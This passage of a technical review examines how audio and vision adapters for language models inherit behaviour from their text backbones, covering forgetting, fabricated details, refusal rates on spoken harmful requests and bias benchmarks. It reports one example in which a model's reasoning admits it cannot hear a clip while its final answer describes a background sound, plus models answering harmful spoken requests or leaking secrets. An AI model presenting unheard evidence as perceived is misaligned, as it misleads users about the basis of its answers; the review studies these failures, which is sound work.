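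Other results in the same paper make the role of perplexity less certain. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, training on all tokens reduced scores on other tasks by 38.2% on average. Skipping the least likely quarter of tokens prevented this drop, but skipping a random quarter reduced it to 8.6%, and skipping the *most* likely quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from skipping some tokens, regardless of which ones.

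The learning rate also mattered. When Llama trained on the same reference solutions at a rate 200 times lower, its performance on other tasks fell by 1.6% instead of 34.7%.

Not every model followed the pattern. Mistral 7B's score on school mathematics rose from 31.69% to 36.85% after it trained on the Python reference solutions, but fell to 22.52% after it trained on its own. Forgetting also varied by behaviour. Gemma 2 2B had large losses elsewhere after training on the reference solutions, but the share of harmful requests it refused barely changed, from 98.46% to 98.84%.

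Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, compared training a model on its own reasoning with training it on GPT-4o's. They first trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B on hard mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They then fine-tuned the original model on that copy's correct solutions. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 32.1% to 53.4%, and its score for following written instructions barely changed, from 80.6% to 80.0%. When they fine-tuned the original model on GPT-4o's solutions instead, its accuracy rose only to 45.0%, and its instruction-following score fell to 64.4%.

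Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. If a model takes one small training step on an example *u*, the log-probability of another example *v* changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(v) \approx \eta\, g_u \cdot g_v$$

where *η* is the learning rate, and $g_u$ and $g_v$ are the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each example more likely. The product is the same with *u* and *v* swapped. So if learning old knowledge made a new solution more likely, learning that solution should in turn support the old knowledge. The symmetry holds only approximately and for single small steps. A solution can also be likely for reasons unrelated to the particular knowledge that a developer wants to protect.

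The copy that wrote the solutions had already learned the task, so it wasn't quite the same model as the learner. "Own wording" here means wording close to the original model's, and the advantage on new problems may come partly from the copy's extra practice.

Self-distillation can also prevent learning. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested an on-policy version whose teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with the correct answer in its prompt. After training on tool use, three of four models kept more of their general abilities than after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. But averaged across four new tasks, all four models learned less than with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B kept its full average on the general tests, but its accuracy on tool use fell from 52.6% to 35.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 66.0%.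 A model may forget little because it learned little, so a forgetting score is hard to interpret without the score on the new task.

Zhu and colleagues got better results by combining the two sources. In their method, the student trains on the text of the correct answer, but at each position it learns to match the probabilities of the copy that has already read that answer. All four models learned more on average than with ordinary fine-tuning, and after training on tool use they also forgot slightly less. A model seems able to learn from external text and keep its earlier abilities if the training leaves some probability on the other wordings it was likely to use.

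Two further studies disagree about on-policy self-distillation. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which trained on one coding task, self-distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores whole answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and found the opposite. With a frozen teacher, the self-distilled model's score on competition mathematics rose from 32.71% to 56.42%, then dropped to 34.38% by the end of the sequence. Its score on tool use ended at 9.93%, down from 48.90% before any training. The model trained with GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. The studies may disagree because they trained on different numbers of tasks.

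*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* also tried ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers written by a copy of the model that had extra information in its prompt. The student learned less and forgot more than with the on-policy method. Because the student didn't have that information, it may have assigned the answers low probability, even though the same model wrote them. A different prompt can lead the same backbone to write text that is improbable for the student, as happened in DeSTA2 with the captions written under an old system prompt.

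The text studies mostly agree with the speech experiment that training on fixed targets close to what the model would write from the same prompt usually disturbs its other abilities less than training on more distant targets. The studies also support the doubts about perplexity, because settings such as the learning rate can matter as much as which model wrote the targets.

### The evidence for images

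Adding vision can damage a language model in similar ways. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Mistral lost accuracy on most language tests, especially in mathematics and science, after training on images and instructions. Restoring the original language weights caused a large drop in accuracy on visual tests, so a developer can't simply undo the damage afterwards. These results don't show how much of the damage came from the wording of the targets.

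*Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) argues that a language model forgets when it has to replace its own writing habits with those of the training data. This can happen during visual instruction tuning because developers usually train the language model at that stage. By this argument, the more the two styles differ, the more the model should change and forget. The paper therefore proposes using training data in the backbone's own style. Lu and colleagues make a similar argument for a frozen backbone, where the adapter has to absorb the style instead.

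Zhang and colleagues directly compared training text from different sources, though for a model that could already process images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs cut into nine pieces, a task on which it had scored zero. One version learned from answers alone, another from GPT-4o's reasoning, and a third from correct reasoning by a copy of the model that had learned the puzzles through reinforcement learning.

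| Training targets | Jigsaw puzzles | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Reading documents (DocVQA) | Whether an object is present (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| Bare answers | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o's reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 74.1 |
| Reasoning by the model's trained copy | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 83.1 |

All three versions learned the puzzles about equally well, but the one trained on the copy's reasoning forgot much less. The smaller 3B model showed the same pattern on most tests, though training on GPT-4o's reasoning caused slightly less forgetting on two document-reading tests.

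In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues stopped the reinforcement learning early, when the copy solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. They paired its reasoning with the correct answers and got similar results. This makes it more likely that the benefit came from familiar wording rather than from the copy's skill.

Some of the apparent forgetting was a change of format. After training on bare answers, the model often responded to requests to locate an object with a plain list of numbers, as in a puzzle solution, when the test required labelled coordinates. *SEFE* (2025) calls this superficial forgetting, rather than a real loss of knowledge, and reduced it substantially by converting 10% of the training data into four other answer styles. Varied answer styles may therefore protect a model's style without self-generated targets, much as varied prompts helped the audio models.

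Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, used a procedure much closer to the one for speech. They gave vision models problems as text, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the models to produce the same reasoning when the problem appeared as a picture of the text. Before training, Qwen3-VL 8B wrote an average of 618 characters in response to text and only 32 in response to a picture. Training raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems shown as pictures from 30.71% to 92.72%. Its accuracy on the text versions went from 93.56% to 94.09%.

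The training restored the model's step-by-step reasoning, and keeping the incorrect reasoning hardly changed the result. When both the vision encoder and the language model were trained, accuracy was 92.57% with only correct reasoning and 91.28% with all of it. But Sun and colleagues didn't compare this with training on another model's reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning from any source might have produced much of the gain.

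No one seems to have run a full counterpart to the speech experiment for images yet. Such an experiment would add vision to a frozen text-only backbone, keep the pictures, descriptions and prompts the same, and change only the model that writes the answers.

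## Traces of text input and invented details in the targets

A target in the backbone's own wording can still be a poor example of an answer about sound. The backbone writes the target from a text description, so the target may refer to that description or include a guess about something the description leaves out. Training then teaches the model to repeat these references and guesses in response to the sound.

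### Reasoning that mentions "metadata"

References to the text are most common with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *ALARM* (Grinberg and Shahmohammadi, 2026) uses such a model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, as a frozen backbone. In its example, a man says "I'm on my way to the meeting." The text description gives his words, the length of the clip, and labels for his emotion (neutral), sex (male), age (34) and language (English). The prompt asks about the tone of his voice. The backbone's reasoning begins by mentioning "an audio snippet with metadata", then takes the answer from the emotion label.

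An adapter trained on this target has to produce vectors that lead the backbone to write about metadata. A user who later plays the model a recording may get an answer about labels that don't exist.

Forbidding such remarks in a system prompt didn't work, because the model often discussed the rules in its reasoning. Other projects do rely on instructions. *SARI* (2025) tells Qwen2.5-72B, which has no built-in reasoning stage, to write a train of thought as if it had "experienced it firsthand", without hinting that it was given a description. *AudSemThinker* (2025) tells its data writer that the trained model should reason from the audio, not from the extracted data. But text from Qwen2.5-72B is an external target for any other backbone, so its wording won't match what that backbone would write itself.

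Grinberg and Shahmohammadi kept the same backbone and added a second step. The backbone first answers from the description as usual. It then receives its own reasoning and answer, with instructions to rewrite both as if it had listened. It also reasons about how to do the rewriting, but the target excludes that reasoning, including any discussion of the rules. To save computing time, they limited this reasoning to 1,536 tokens.

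| Version | How it begins | How it reports the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "We are given an audio snippet with metadata" | "From the metadata provided, we see: emotion: Neutral" |
| Rewritten, no limit | "Okay, I listen to the audio clip." | "I perceive the emotional state as neutral" |
| Rewritten, 1,536-token limit | "I hear an audio clip that lasts 1 second" | "From the audio I perceive: emotional tone: neutral" |

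The rewriting changes the stated source of the information but not the information itself. The version without a limit also describes perceiving "the age as 34", though nobody can hear a person's exact age in a one-second clip. The original text correctly attributed the number to a label, while the rewritten text presents it as something heard.

Rewriting could also undo some of the benefit of self-generation. Grinberg and Shahmohammadi argue that the targets still match the backbone's output because the same model wrote them. But it wrote them under rewriting instructions that are missing in training, and a changed prompt can affect the targets' style, as the system prompt in *AzeroS* did. Grinberg and Shahmohammadi don't report the perplexity of the rewritten text given the original description and question, which would show how well the text still matches the backbone's output.

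### Did the rewriting help?

The finished system, ALARM-E, scored 61.3% on MMSU, a set of 5,000 questions about spoken language. (VoiceBench has a separate knowledge test with the same name.) Only two versions of the much more heavily trained MiMo-Audio scored higher, at 61.7% and 62.9%.

However, several things changed at once. ALARM-E has four audio encoders, gets no automatic transcript, and was trained on about 17,000 hours of audio with over 2 million different prompts. The table compares it with two simpler versions that use only the Whisper encoder, and with DeSTA2.5-Audio. The MMAU scores come from a revised version of the benchmark, so they differ from the earlier ones. MMAR is a harder set of questions on speech, sound and music.

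| Model | MMAU, speech | MMAU, overall | MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper only, trained on spoken questions | 73.0 | 55.2 | 49.1 |
| Whisper only, trained on the whole collection | 57.1 | 52.0 | 37.3 |
| ALARM-E | 77.2 | 65.3 | 48.7 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 71.5 | 66.0 | 50.8 |

ALARM-E leads DeSTA2.5-Audio on speech but trails it slightly on the other two measures. On the full MMAU test, which has nine times as many questions, its lead on speech shrinks from 5.7 points to 1.8.

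No experiment compares original and rewritten targets on the same recordings. The closest comparison is between the two Whisper-only models, and it provides little evidence that rewriting helps. The spoken questions needed less rewriting because a text model already expects a person's question as input, and Grinberg and Shahmohammadi used the backbone's original answers for at least a quarter of them. Adding the rest of the collection, where targets were normally rewritten, lowered the score on speech by 16 points. Rewriting may not have caused the drop, since the added data covered very different tasks and a single speech encoder may have been unable to handle them all. But ALARM-E also takes half of its audio vectors from the adapter trained on spoken questions, so the rewritten text may have contributed little to its best results.

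The examples are therefore the main argument for rewriting. It's reasonable to remove mentions of metadata from a product that people speak to, even if its scores don't improve.

### Questions that the description can't answer

Suppose a description has no information about background noise and the prompt is a question about how noisy the recording is. The backbone has to guess or decline to answer. If it guesses "very little noise" for 1,000 such recordings and half of them are noisy, 500 targets are false. The adapter learns nothing about noise from the 1,000 targets, and the model learns to answer "very little noise" for every recording.

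Declining causes a different problem. If the recording is full of traffic noise but the target answer is that there isn't enough information, training rewards the model for declining a question it could have answered by listening.

Grinberg and Shahmohammadi criticise DeSTA2.5-Audio because Lu and colleagues drew their prompts at random and didn't check whether the description could answer them. The prompt about where a recording took place, for instance, has no answer in the description of "If not me, then who?" Grinberg and Shahmohammadi also object that software filled in missing parts of some descriptions, such as the transcripts for a collection of celebrity interviews, which can add errors.

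They select prompts in two steps:

1. A larger text model, Qwen3-30B, reads each description and writes 20 prompts for it.
2. The same model then removes any prompt that the description can't answer, or that gives away the text with a phrase like "provided metadata". One of the remaining prompts, chosen at random, goes to the backbone.

The filter should remove many forced guesses, but the model that does the checking also wrote the prompts and may miss its own mistakes. Grinberg and Shahmohammadi say the filter reduces the risk of hallucinations (invented details). They don't report how often either dataset contains them, and they don't train a model without the filter.

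Lu and colleagues report the opposite tendency in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which often answered "I don't have enough information" on unfamiliar tasks instead of making something up. They attribute this to the backbone's existing behaviour and their training, and consider it valuable in a deployed system. They give no rate either. If they are right, some of the random prompts helped by producing refusals, and a strict filter would remove those along with the guesses. A better filter might keep questions that no recording could answer, such as what colour a barking dog is, and drop those that the recording could answer but its text description can't.

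### Reading too much into a line

A filter on prompts can't catch every invented detail, because the backbone can add things even when the question is answerable. When prompted for the core of a clip whose speaker says "If not me, then who?", Llama wrote a target that describes her as "questioning one's identity and purpose". The description Llama was given contains her words and a label for sadness, but nothing about identity or purpose. People often use this line to urge someone to take responsibility, so she might equally have been volunteering for an unpleasant job.

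Gemma 3 went even further and wrote that the woman was questioning her worth. Qwen2.5 only quoted the line and described the voice. So the amount of interpretation depends on which model writes the targets, and using the backbone means accepting its tendency toward psychological interpretation.

This fault is milder than a false statement about noise, since the words and the sadness make the interpretation possible. But a model trained on many such targets could learn to attach a mental state to any sad voice. Finding these targets would require checking each statement in an answer against the description. Nobody seems to have done that for the 5 million targets, so it isn't clear whether the example is typical.

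### Teaching a model which sounds are absent

Models also report sounds that aren't in a recording. Training only on descriptions encourages this because they list what is present, so the model gets few examples where the correct answer is "no". In *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, Kuan and Lee (2025) had the backbone generate text about missing sounds too. They extended the method, now called BALSa, in *From Alignment to Advancement* (2025).

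The backbone, Llama 3.1 8B, stays frozen and receives a caption or a list of sound labels. When given "A woman talks nearby as water pours" and prompted to replay the audio, it writes that water is pouring and a woman is talking in the background. When prompted for absent sounds, it lists a passing car, birdsong and a barking dog. Kuan and Lee then trained an adapter on these answers, using 316 hours of everyday sounds.

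The absent-sound targets are guesses, because a caption doesn't list every sound in a recording. Birds may well be singing faintly behind the woman and the water, and the target would then train the model to deny a sound it could detect. Kuan and Lee don't report how often this happens.

They tested the models on 407 clips from AudioCaps, a captioned collection that also supplied training data. For each question, they asked whether a clip contained a particular sound. Half of the sounds were on the clip's list of labels, and the other half were chosen at random from sounds not on it. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" for present and absent sounds, calculated from the published F1 scores and the overall share of "yes" answers. The F1 score in the last column combines precision and recall, averaged over the "yes" and "no" questions.

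| Training targets | "Yes" to present sounds | "Yes" to absent sounds | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present sounds only | 91% | 58% | 64.1 |
| Present and absent sounds, in separate targets | 91% | 36% | 77.1 |
| Present and absent sounds, in the same target | 86% | 37% | 74.2 |
| Separate targets, then differences between two clips | 87% | 17% | 85.0 |
| Separate targets, then captions for two clips | 81% | 13% | 84.5 |
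| OpenAQA questions, original answers | 90% | 38% | 75.4 |
| OpenAQA questions, backbone's answers | 81% | 24% | 78.2 |

Adding targets about absent sounds, without changing the total number of examples, cut false reports from 58% to 36%. The model still recognised 91% of the sounds that were present. If it had only become more likely to answer "no", it would also have missed more real sounds, so it must have become better at telling present sounds from absent ones.

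The last two rows use OpenAQA, a public set of questions and answers about sounds produced by other language models and fixed rules. Training on its questions with the backbone's answers worked slightly better overall than the absent-sound prompts. Training on the original answers worked nearly as well, but the model lost much of its ability to follow instructions. Specific questions may therefore reduce false reports without a special prompt for absent sounds. The source of the answers can still matter a great deal, since a model trained on Gemini's lists of present and absent sounds answered "yes" to 77% of questions about absent sounds.

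Further training on pairs of clips gave the highest scores, though it added less than the absent-sound targets had. The backbone read two captions and either explained the difference or captioned each clip, and both tasks worked about equally well. Kuan and Lee conclude that training on pairs is enough, without explicit comparison. But these models also made two passes through 91,000 additional examples, and no version got the same amount of extra training on single clips.

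Choosing the absent sounds at random probably makes the test easier, since few people would expect a helicopter in a kitchen. A sound that usually accompanies those present, such as cutlery in a restaurant, would be harder to rule out. Kuan and Lee also leave out speech, where a model might invent words or emotions.

A later benchmark, *AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026), tests the same skill with multiple-choice questions about sounds. Kuan and Lee replaced the correct option with "None of the above" and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form.

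| Model | Animals | Human sounds such as coughs | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALSa, trained on two clips | 74.9% | 28.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20.5% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| GAMA | 27.6% | 33.3% | 54.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

BALSa led on animal sounds, but it had evidently trained on the test recordings. These came from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second clips that lasts about 2.8 hours in total, and BALSa's training data included the same amount of ESC-50. The older model GAMA did better on the other two kinds of sound. BALSa also handled questions that no recording could answer, such as the colour of a dog, but it scored 79.5% to 89.8%, no better than Qwen2.5-Omni.

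Every model improved when instructed to choose "None of the above" if no option fitted, so some of the errors must come from a tendency to pick a listed answer rather than from a failure to recognise the sound.

### Telling style from hearing

A model can easily learn phrases like "I hear", so they don't prove that it perceives the sound. *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, reports that audio models often reason from a transcript or caption, for instance calling a song sad because of its lyrics and not its minor key. The StepFun team calls this textual surrogate reasoning. Their system differs from those above because training changes the backbone and the model writes new reasoning from the audio itself. To counter textual surrogate reasoning, they kept only reasoning that mentioned features of the sound, made sense and, where they could check, reached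 the right answer.

Some of the model's answers wrongly stated that it couldn't process audio. The rate of such answers on 5,000 test items fell from 6.76% to 2.63% after training on filtered answers, and to 0.02% after further training on 8,000 pairs of good and bad answers.

But a model can stop making such claims without listening any better. In one of the report's showcase examples, a user asks what kind of place a speaker is in. The model repeatedly writes in its reasoning that it can't hear the clip, then reasons from the topic of the speech, which is government. Yet in its final answer it describes a "subtle but consistent" background sound and chooses a street with traffic, so anyone who saw only that answer would think the model had listened.

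A better test changes the sound and keeps the text the same. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this in the simplest way, by asking eight audio models multiple-choice questions with and without the recording. On MMAU, where guessing gives 25%, DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 65.2% with audio and 28.1% without, and its text backbone scored 28.4%. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0% with audio and 60.9% without, so it could answer most of the questions from the text alone.

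This is good evidence that DeSTA2.5-Audio's answers depend on the recording, and that self-generated targets did more than teach it to write as if it had heard the audio. The adapter may not account for the whole effect, because removing the audio also removes the automatic transcript. The measure is also somewhat noisy. On the related benchmark MMAU-Pro, DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 31.3% without audio and its backbone scored 20.3%, although the two have the same language weights. That gap presumably comes from differences in the prompts or the scoring.

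Foo and colleagues left the audio out entirely instead of using silence. Silence can affect a model's answers, and *When Silence Matters* (2025) studies this effect by adding silence, synthetic noise or unrelated sounds to questions that need only text.

*Escape the Language Prior* (2026) describes a test for reasoning models that removes the audio partway through a response. On 200 questions that require listening, the model began its reasoning with the recording, then continued from the same opening text once with the audio and once without. Even when the model had half of the original response, the text could not fully replace the recording, so the later reasoning still drew on the sound, at least in the one model tested this way.

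Another way to track what the adapter conveys, without relying on wording, is to compare the backbone's internal vectors with sentences about the speaker or the sound. Lu and colleagues did this during training and found that the speaker's gender was almost as clear after one pass through the data as at the end, while emotions and animal sounds kept getting clearer. A change in phrasing alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

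These tests don't show whether ALARM's rewriting improves the model's listening or only how it describes what it hears. Finding out would require training two adapters on the same recordings, one with the original targets and one with the rewritten ones. Researchers could then play both models pairs of clips that differ in a single feature, such as traffic behind the same spoken sentence. If rewriting teaches only style, the model trained on the rewritten targets will write "I hear" more often but won't describe the difference between the clips any more accurately.

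## What the new modality inherits: refusals, errors and social bias

A model trained to respond to sound the way its backbone responds to text also inherits the backbone's behavior. Some of that behavior is worth keeping, especially refusing harmful requests.

### Refusing harmful requests in speech

VoiceBench includes 520 blunt requests for harmful help, about 12 words each, which a synthetic voice reads aloud. The first four rows of the table come from *AzeroS* and share one frozen backbone, Qwen2.5 7B, so they also share its score on written requests. The other rows come from *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026).

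| Model | Refused in writing | Refused in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, given Whisper's transcripts | 99.04% | 98.27% |
| Adapter trained on transcripts | 99.04% | 3.46% |
| Adapter trained on the backbone's repetitions | 99.04% | 95.96% |
| Adapter trained on the backbone's uninstructed replies | 99.04% | 98.27% |
| DiVA | 99.23% | 98.27% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.73% | 96.73% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.88% | 57.50% |
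| VITA | 95.19% | 26.73% |

With uninstructed replies as targets, the speech model refused only four fewer requests than the backbone did in writing.

The refusal rate of 3.46% is probably so low because most of the 502 answers without a refusal were transcripts of the request. Chen and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a set phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". A model that has learned only to transcribe writes the request back without such a phrase, so its answer isn't counted as a refusal. *AzeroS* doesn't report how many of the 502 answers, if any, gave harmful help. The low scores of some other models are more worrying, because Chen and colleagues found that models such as Mini-Omni answered harmful spoken requests directly.

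Phrase matching can also err in the other direction. "Sorry, I cannot make out the recording" would count as a refusal.

The repetition row is the best evidence of where refusals come from. The backbone wrote those targets by repeating ordinary sentences from acted dialogue, interviews and read speech, which presumably contain few requests for help with a crime. The model still refused 96% of the harmful requests. It can't have learned this by imitating refusals in its targets, so the frozen backbone must have responded to the speech much as it responds to text. DiVA shows that a model can keep refusing even when it loses other abilities. It scored at chance on VoiceBench's spoken multiple-choice questions but refused nearly every harmful request.

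Qwen2-Audio refused equally often in both modalities without self-generated targets, so they aren't the only way to get this result. Nobody has shown that they work better than external targets here, either. Lu and colleagues changed only the source of the targets, but they measured hearing and instruction-following, not refusals.

How the backbone writes its targets slightly affects the refusal rate. When the Tencent team had it write as a chatty virtual human, the rate fell from 99.04% to 96.92%, a drop of 11 refusals out of 520 requests. Adding targets with full descriptions raised it to 98.46%.

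### Real voices, accents and tone

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test than blunt requests in a clear synthetic voice. For it, 52 researchers recorded harmful requests and stereotyped statements in their own voices, in five languages. The participants did not try to trick the models. One might say "Women are not as logical as men" and then type a question asking whether this could be true. The results cover the 26 participants who agreed to the release of their recordings.

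Depending on the model, 10% to 44% of the answers to speech were harmful or controversial (borderline). Phi-4-Multimodal, the model at 44%, has a perfect refusal score on VoiceBench in the Tencent team's table, so a model can refuse every blunt request and still handle subtler ones badly. Models also did worse outside English, where 10.0% of answers were clearly harmful, compared with 5.1% in English. VoiceBench can't measure this difference because it tests only English.

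Most models gave more harmful or controversial answers to speech than to text. Part of that difference may arise because the spoken version splits the request between a recording and a typed question. But even adding silence or background noise to an entirely written request raised Voxtral's share of harmful or controversial answers by up to 20 percentage points.

Accent mattered less than earlier work with synthetic voices had suggested. A non-native English accent made a negligible or statistically insignificant difference in five of the eight models, and Savoldi and colleagues found no systematic difference between men and women. The largest accent effect, in GPT-realtime-2, came from answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the speaker. These answers, which Savoldi and colleagues label "safe by accident", made up 9.9% of that model's answers overall. Under VoiceBench's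 scoring, most of them would count as failures to refuse.

In *VoxSafeBench*, however, the speech models that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in writing, although sustained pressure over several turns made them refuse less often in both. Both results can be right, since *RedVox* includes many stereotypes and borderline requests that don't trigger a clear refusal in the first place.

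A model can still refuse harmful requests in speech while other trained behaviour gets worse. Gemini-3-Pro refused 92.1% of harmful English requests when they were spoken and 82.5% when they were written. But it disclosed secrets such as account numbers in response to 77.7% of clean spoken requests, compared with 23.9% of written ones.

Sometimes the safe answer depends on who is speaking. Wang and colleagues used a synthetic child's voice to ask questions suited to adults, such as how to use a power drill. When asked directly, Qwen3-Omni identified the speaker as a child 90% of the time, but only 0.5% of its answers to the questions took the speaker's age into account. For Gemini-3-Pro, the figure was 39.5%, and it rose to 85.0% when the transcript included the words "The speaker is a child".

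Targets made from plain transcripts would build in this failure. Adding an age label to the text stand-in would let the backbone write a more cautious target for a child. Neither benchmark tested AzeroS, DiVA or DeSTA2.5-Audio, so we don't know how reliably they refuse under these conditions.

### Two faults that DiVA took from Llama 3

Held and colleagues traced two of DiVA's faults to its backbone, Llama 3. The first appeared when they asked DiVA whether recorded clips were sarcastic or humorous and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". "Yes" was more probable for over 90% of the clips, and DiVA did no better than chance on either task. Llama 3 behaves in much the same way with text. It almost always generates an argument that a passage is funny, even when the passage is obviously serious.

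The second fault is that DiVA, when translating English speech, tended to write Chinese and Japanese in the Latin alphabet. For example, "good morning" might become "ohayō gozaimasu" instead of "おはようございます". The test compares each translation with a reference in the native script, so even a perfect translation in Latin letters scores close to zero. Held and colleagues found the same strong tendency in Llama 3's translations of written sentences.

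Both habits existed before DiVA had processed any audio, and its training involved neither task. Training only moved the response to speech closer to the frozen backbone's response to text, so DiVA probably inherited both habits from the backbone.

Held and colleagues don't report a matching "Yes" rate for Llama 3, DiVA's backbone, so DiVA's tendency could be slightly stronger or weaker than Llama 3's, but nothing they report suggests amplification.

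The losses don't separate good behaviour from bad, so DiVA kept both Llama's refusals and its romanised Japanese. Such faults take little effort to find, because a developer can test the backbone on text before training an adapter.

### How a label can bring in a stereotype

A transcript may reveal something about the speaker, for instance if they mention a husband or a home country. More detailed text stand-ins for speech also label the speaker's gender, age or accent, and the backbone can respond to these labels with stereotypes.

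Suppose several people ask, "What job should I retrain for?" The backbone recommends nursing in 40% of its replies when the speaker is labeled "female" and in 30% when the speaker is labeled "male". These replies become the training targets for recordings of women and men asking the question. The loss is lowest if the model infers gender from the voice and reproduces the gap of 10 percentage points. A model that learns to do this recommends nursing more often to women than to men, even if they never mention their gender.

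*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) describes this harm as a response shaped by stereotyped assumptions about the speaker when nobody asked the model to consider age or gender. The bias in the example is no stronger than it was in text, but it reaches more people because any speaker's voice can trigger it, whereas in text someone had to write down the user's gender.

Copying alone would tend to narrow the gap slightly. If the adapter conveys the wrong gender for 5% of women and 5% of men, the model recommends nursing to 39.5% of women and 30.5% of men, a gap of 9 points instead of 10. The gap grows only if something else favours the stereotyped answers, such as a rule for selecting which replies to keep.

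The examples in *AzeroS* show that labels can appear in the targets. When a cheerful man asked what to do if somebody walked in, the uninstructed backbone wrote a line of dialogue under the heading "Male Voice (Happy Emotion)". Neither that reply nor the one that told a speaker she was a young woman contains a stereotype. Other prompts may be riskier. The pool that Lu and colleagues used includes role-play and a question about where a recording took place, and a backbone given an accent label might answer by guessing a country. Nobody seems to have counted how often such targets contain stereotypes.

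Leaving out all the labels would close this route, but it would also remove the information that lets the backbone answer a child more cautiously. A more selective approach is to generate each target twice, with the label swapped the second time, and inspect the pairs that differ. It is reasonable to give a child and an adult different advice on using a power drill, but usually not to give a man and a woman different career advice. The backbone would have to pick its most likely token at each step, or write several replies per label, so that chance differences don't obscure those caused by the label.

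### Speech models compared with their backbones

In *VoiceBBQ*, Choi and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio's pattern of bias closely follows its backbone's. They used some questions that the accompanying story answers and some ambiguous ones that it doesn't. For example, an ambiguous story might mention an old man and a young man on a computer course without saying who struggled. If the question is who did, the right response is that nobody can tell. The table averages the published bias scores over the 11 categories and gives each speech model's correlation with its backbone across those categories.

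| Model | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, answer given | Correlation, ambiguous | Correlation, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (text) | −0.24 | −0.31 | | |
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 (text) | −0.22 | −0.31 | | |
| LLaMA-Omni | −0.06 | −0.20 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

LLaMA-Omni follows its backbone much less closely. Choi and colleagues suspect that its separate set of spoken-instruction data reshaped the biases.

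The paper describes bias in the Qwen family as increasing, but the change from −0.24 to −0.15 is towards zero. On ambiguous questions, both speech models were closer to zero than their backbones in every category, so this test gives no sign of amplification. Where the abstract says that LLaMA-Omni amplifies gender and accent bias, it means that the model is sensitive to the speaker's voice, not that its bias increased over Llama 3.1.

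The scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. In the original text benchmark, negative scores mean answers that go against the stereotype, so it isn't clear that the test measured prejudice in the usual sense. A score near zero can also come from poor comprehension, because a model that guesses shows no consistent bias. LLaMA-Omni scored at chance on VoiceBench's spoken multiple-choice questions, so its low bias score is less reassuring.

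The speaker's voice also affected bias. LLaMA-Omni's bias score differed by up to 7.3 points between male and female voices reading the same words, with the largest gap on questions about race combined with income. Qwen2-Audio's score differed by less than 1 point in every category but one. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their encoders, since LLaMA-Omni uses a frozen Whisper encoder while Qwen2-Audio's was trained further. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. If the encoders are responsible, the many systems that combine frozen encoders with self-generated targets would be worth testing for the same effect.

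In a larger study of gender in the LLaMA-Omni family, Choi and colleagues, from the same university group, took 449 questions with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female option, and had four male and four female synthetic voices read each question. They measured how far six models leaned towards the male options (zero means no lean) and how well each model agreed with its text backbone (zero means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement).

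| Model | Lean towards male options | Agreement with backbone |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 8B | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 0.5B | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 3B | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 7B | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 14B | 0.17 | 0.54 |

In the paper's text, the lean is described as significant in all six models, but the table shows no significant lean for the 3B model. The two models with the strongest lean agreed least with their backbones, so simple inheritance is a poor explanation for their lean. The lean could come from the Whisper encoder, as Choi and colleagues argue, or from the instruction data.

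The models also gave men and women largely the same answers to questions where the answers should differ, such as "What are my sex chromosomes?" They could favour male stereotypes while making little use of the speaker's gender.

Wang and colleagues compared text and speech within the same models, so their results show what changes with the modality but not what a model inherited from its original backbone. They described two equally qualified candidates to each model and counted an answer as fair if it expressed no preference. On English questions about competence, Gemini-3-Pro was fair 69.3% of the time in text and 53.2% in speech. Kimi-Audio was fair more often in speech, at 37.2% compared with 2.1% in text.

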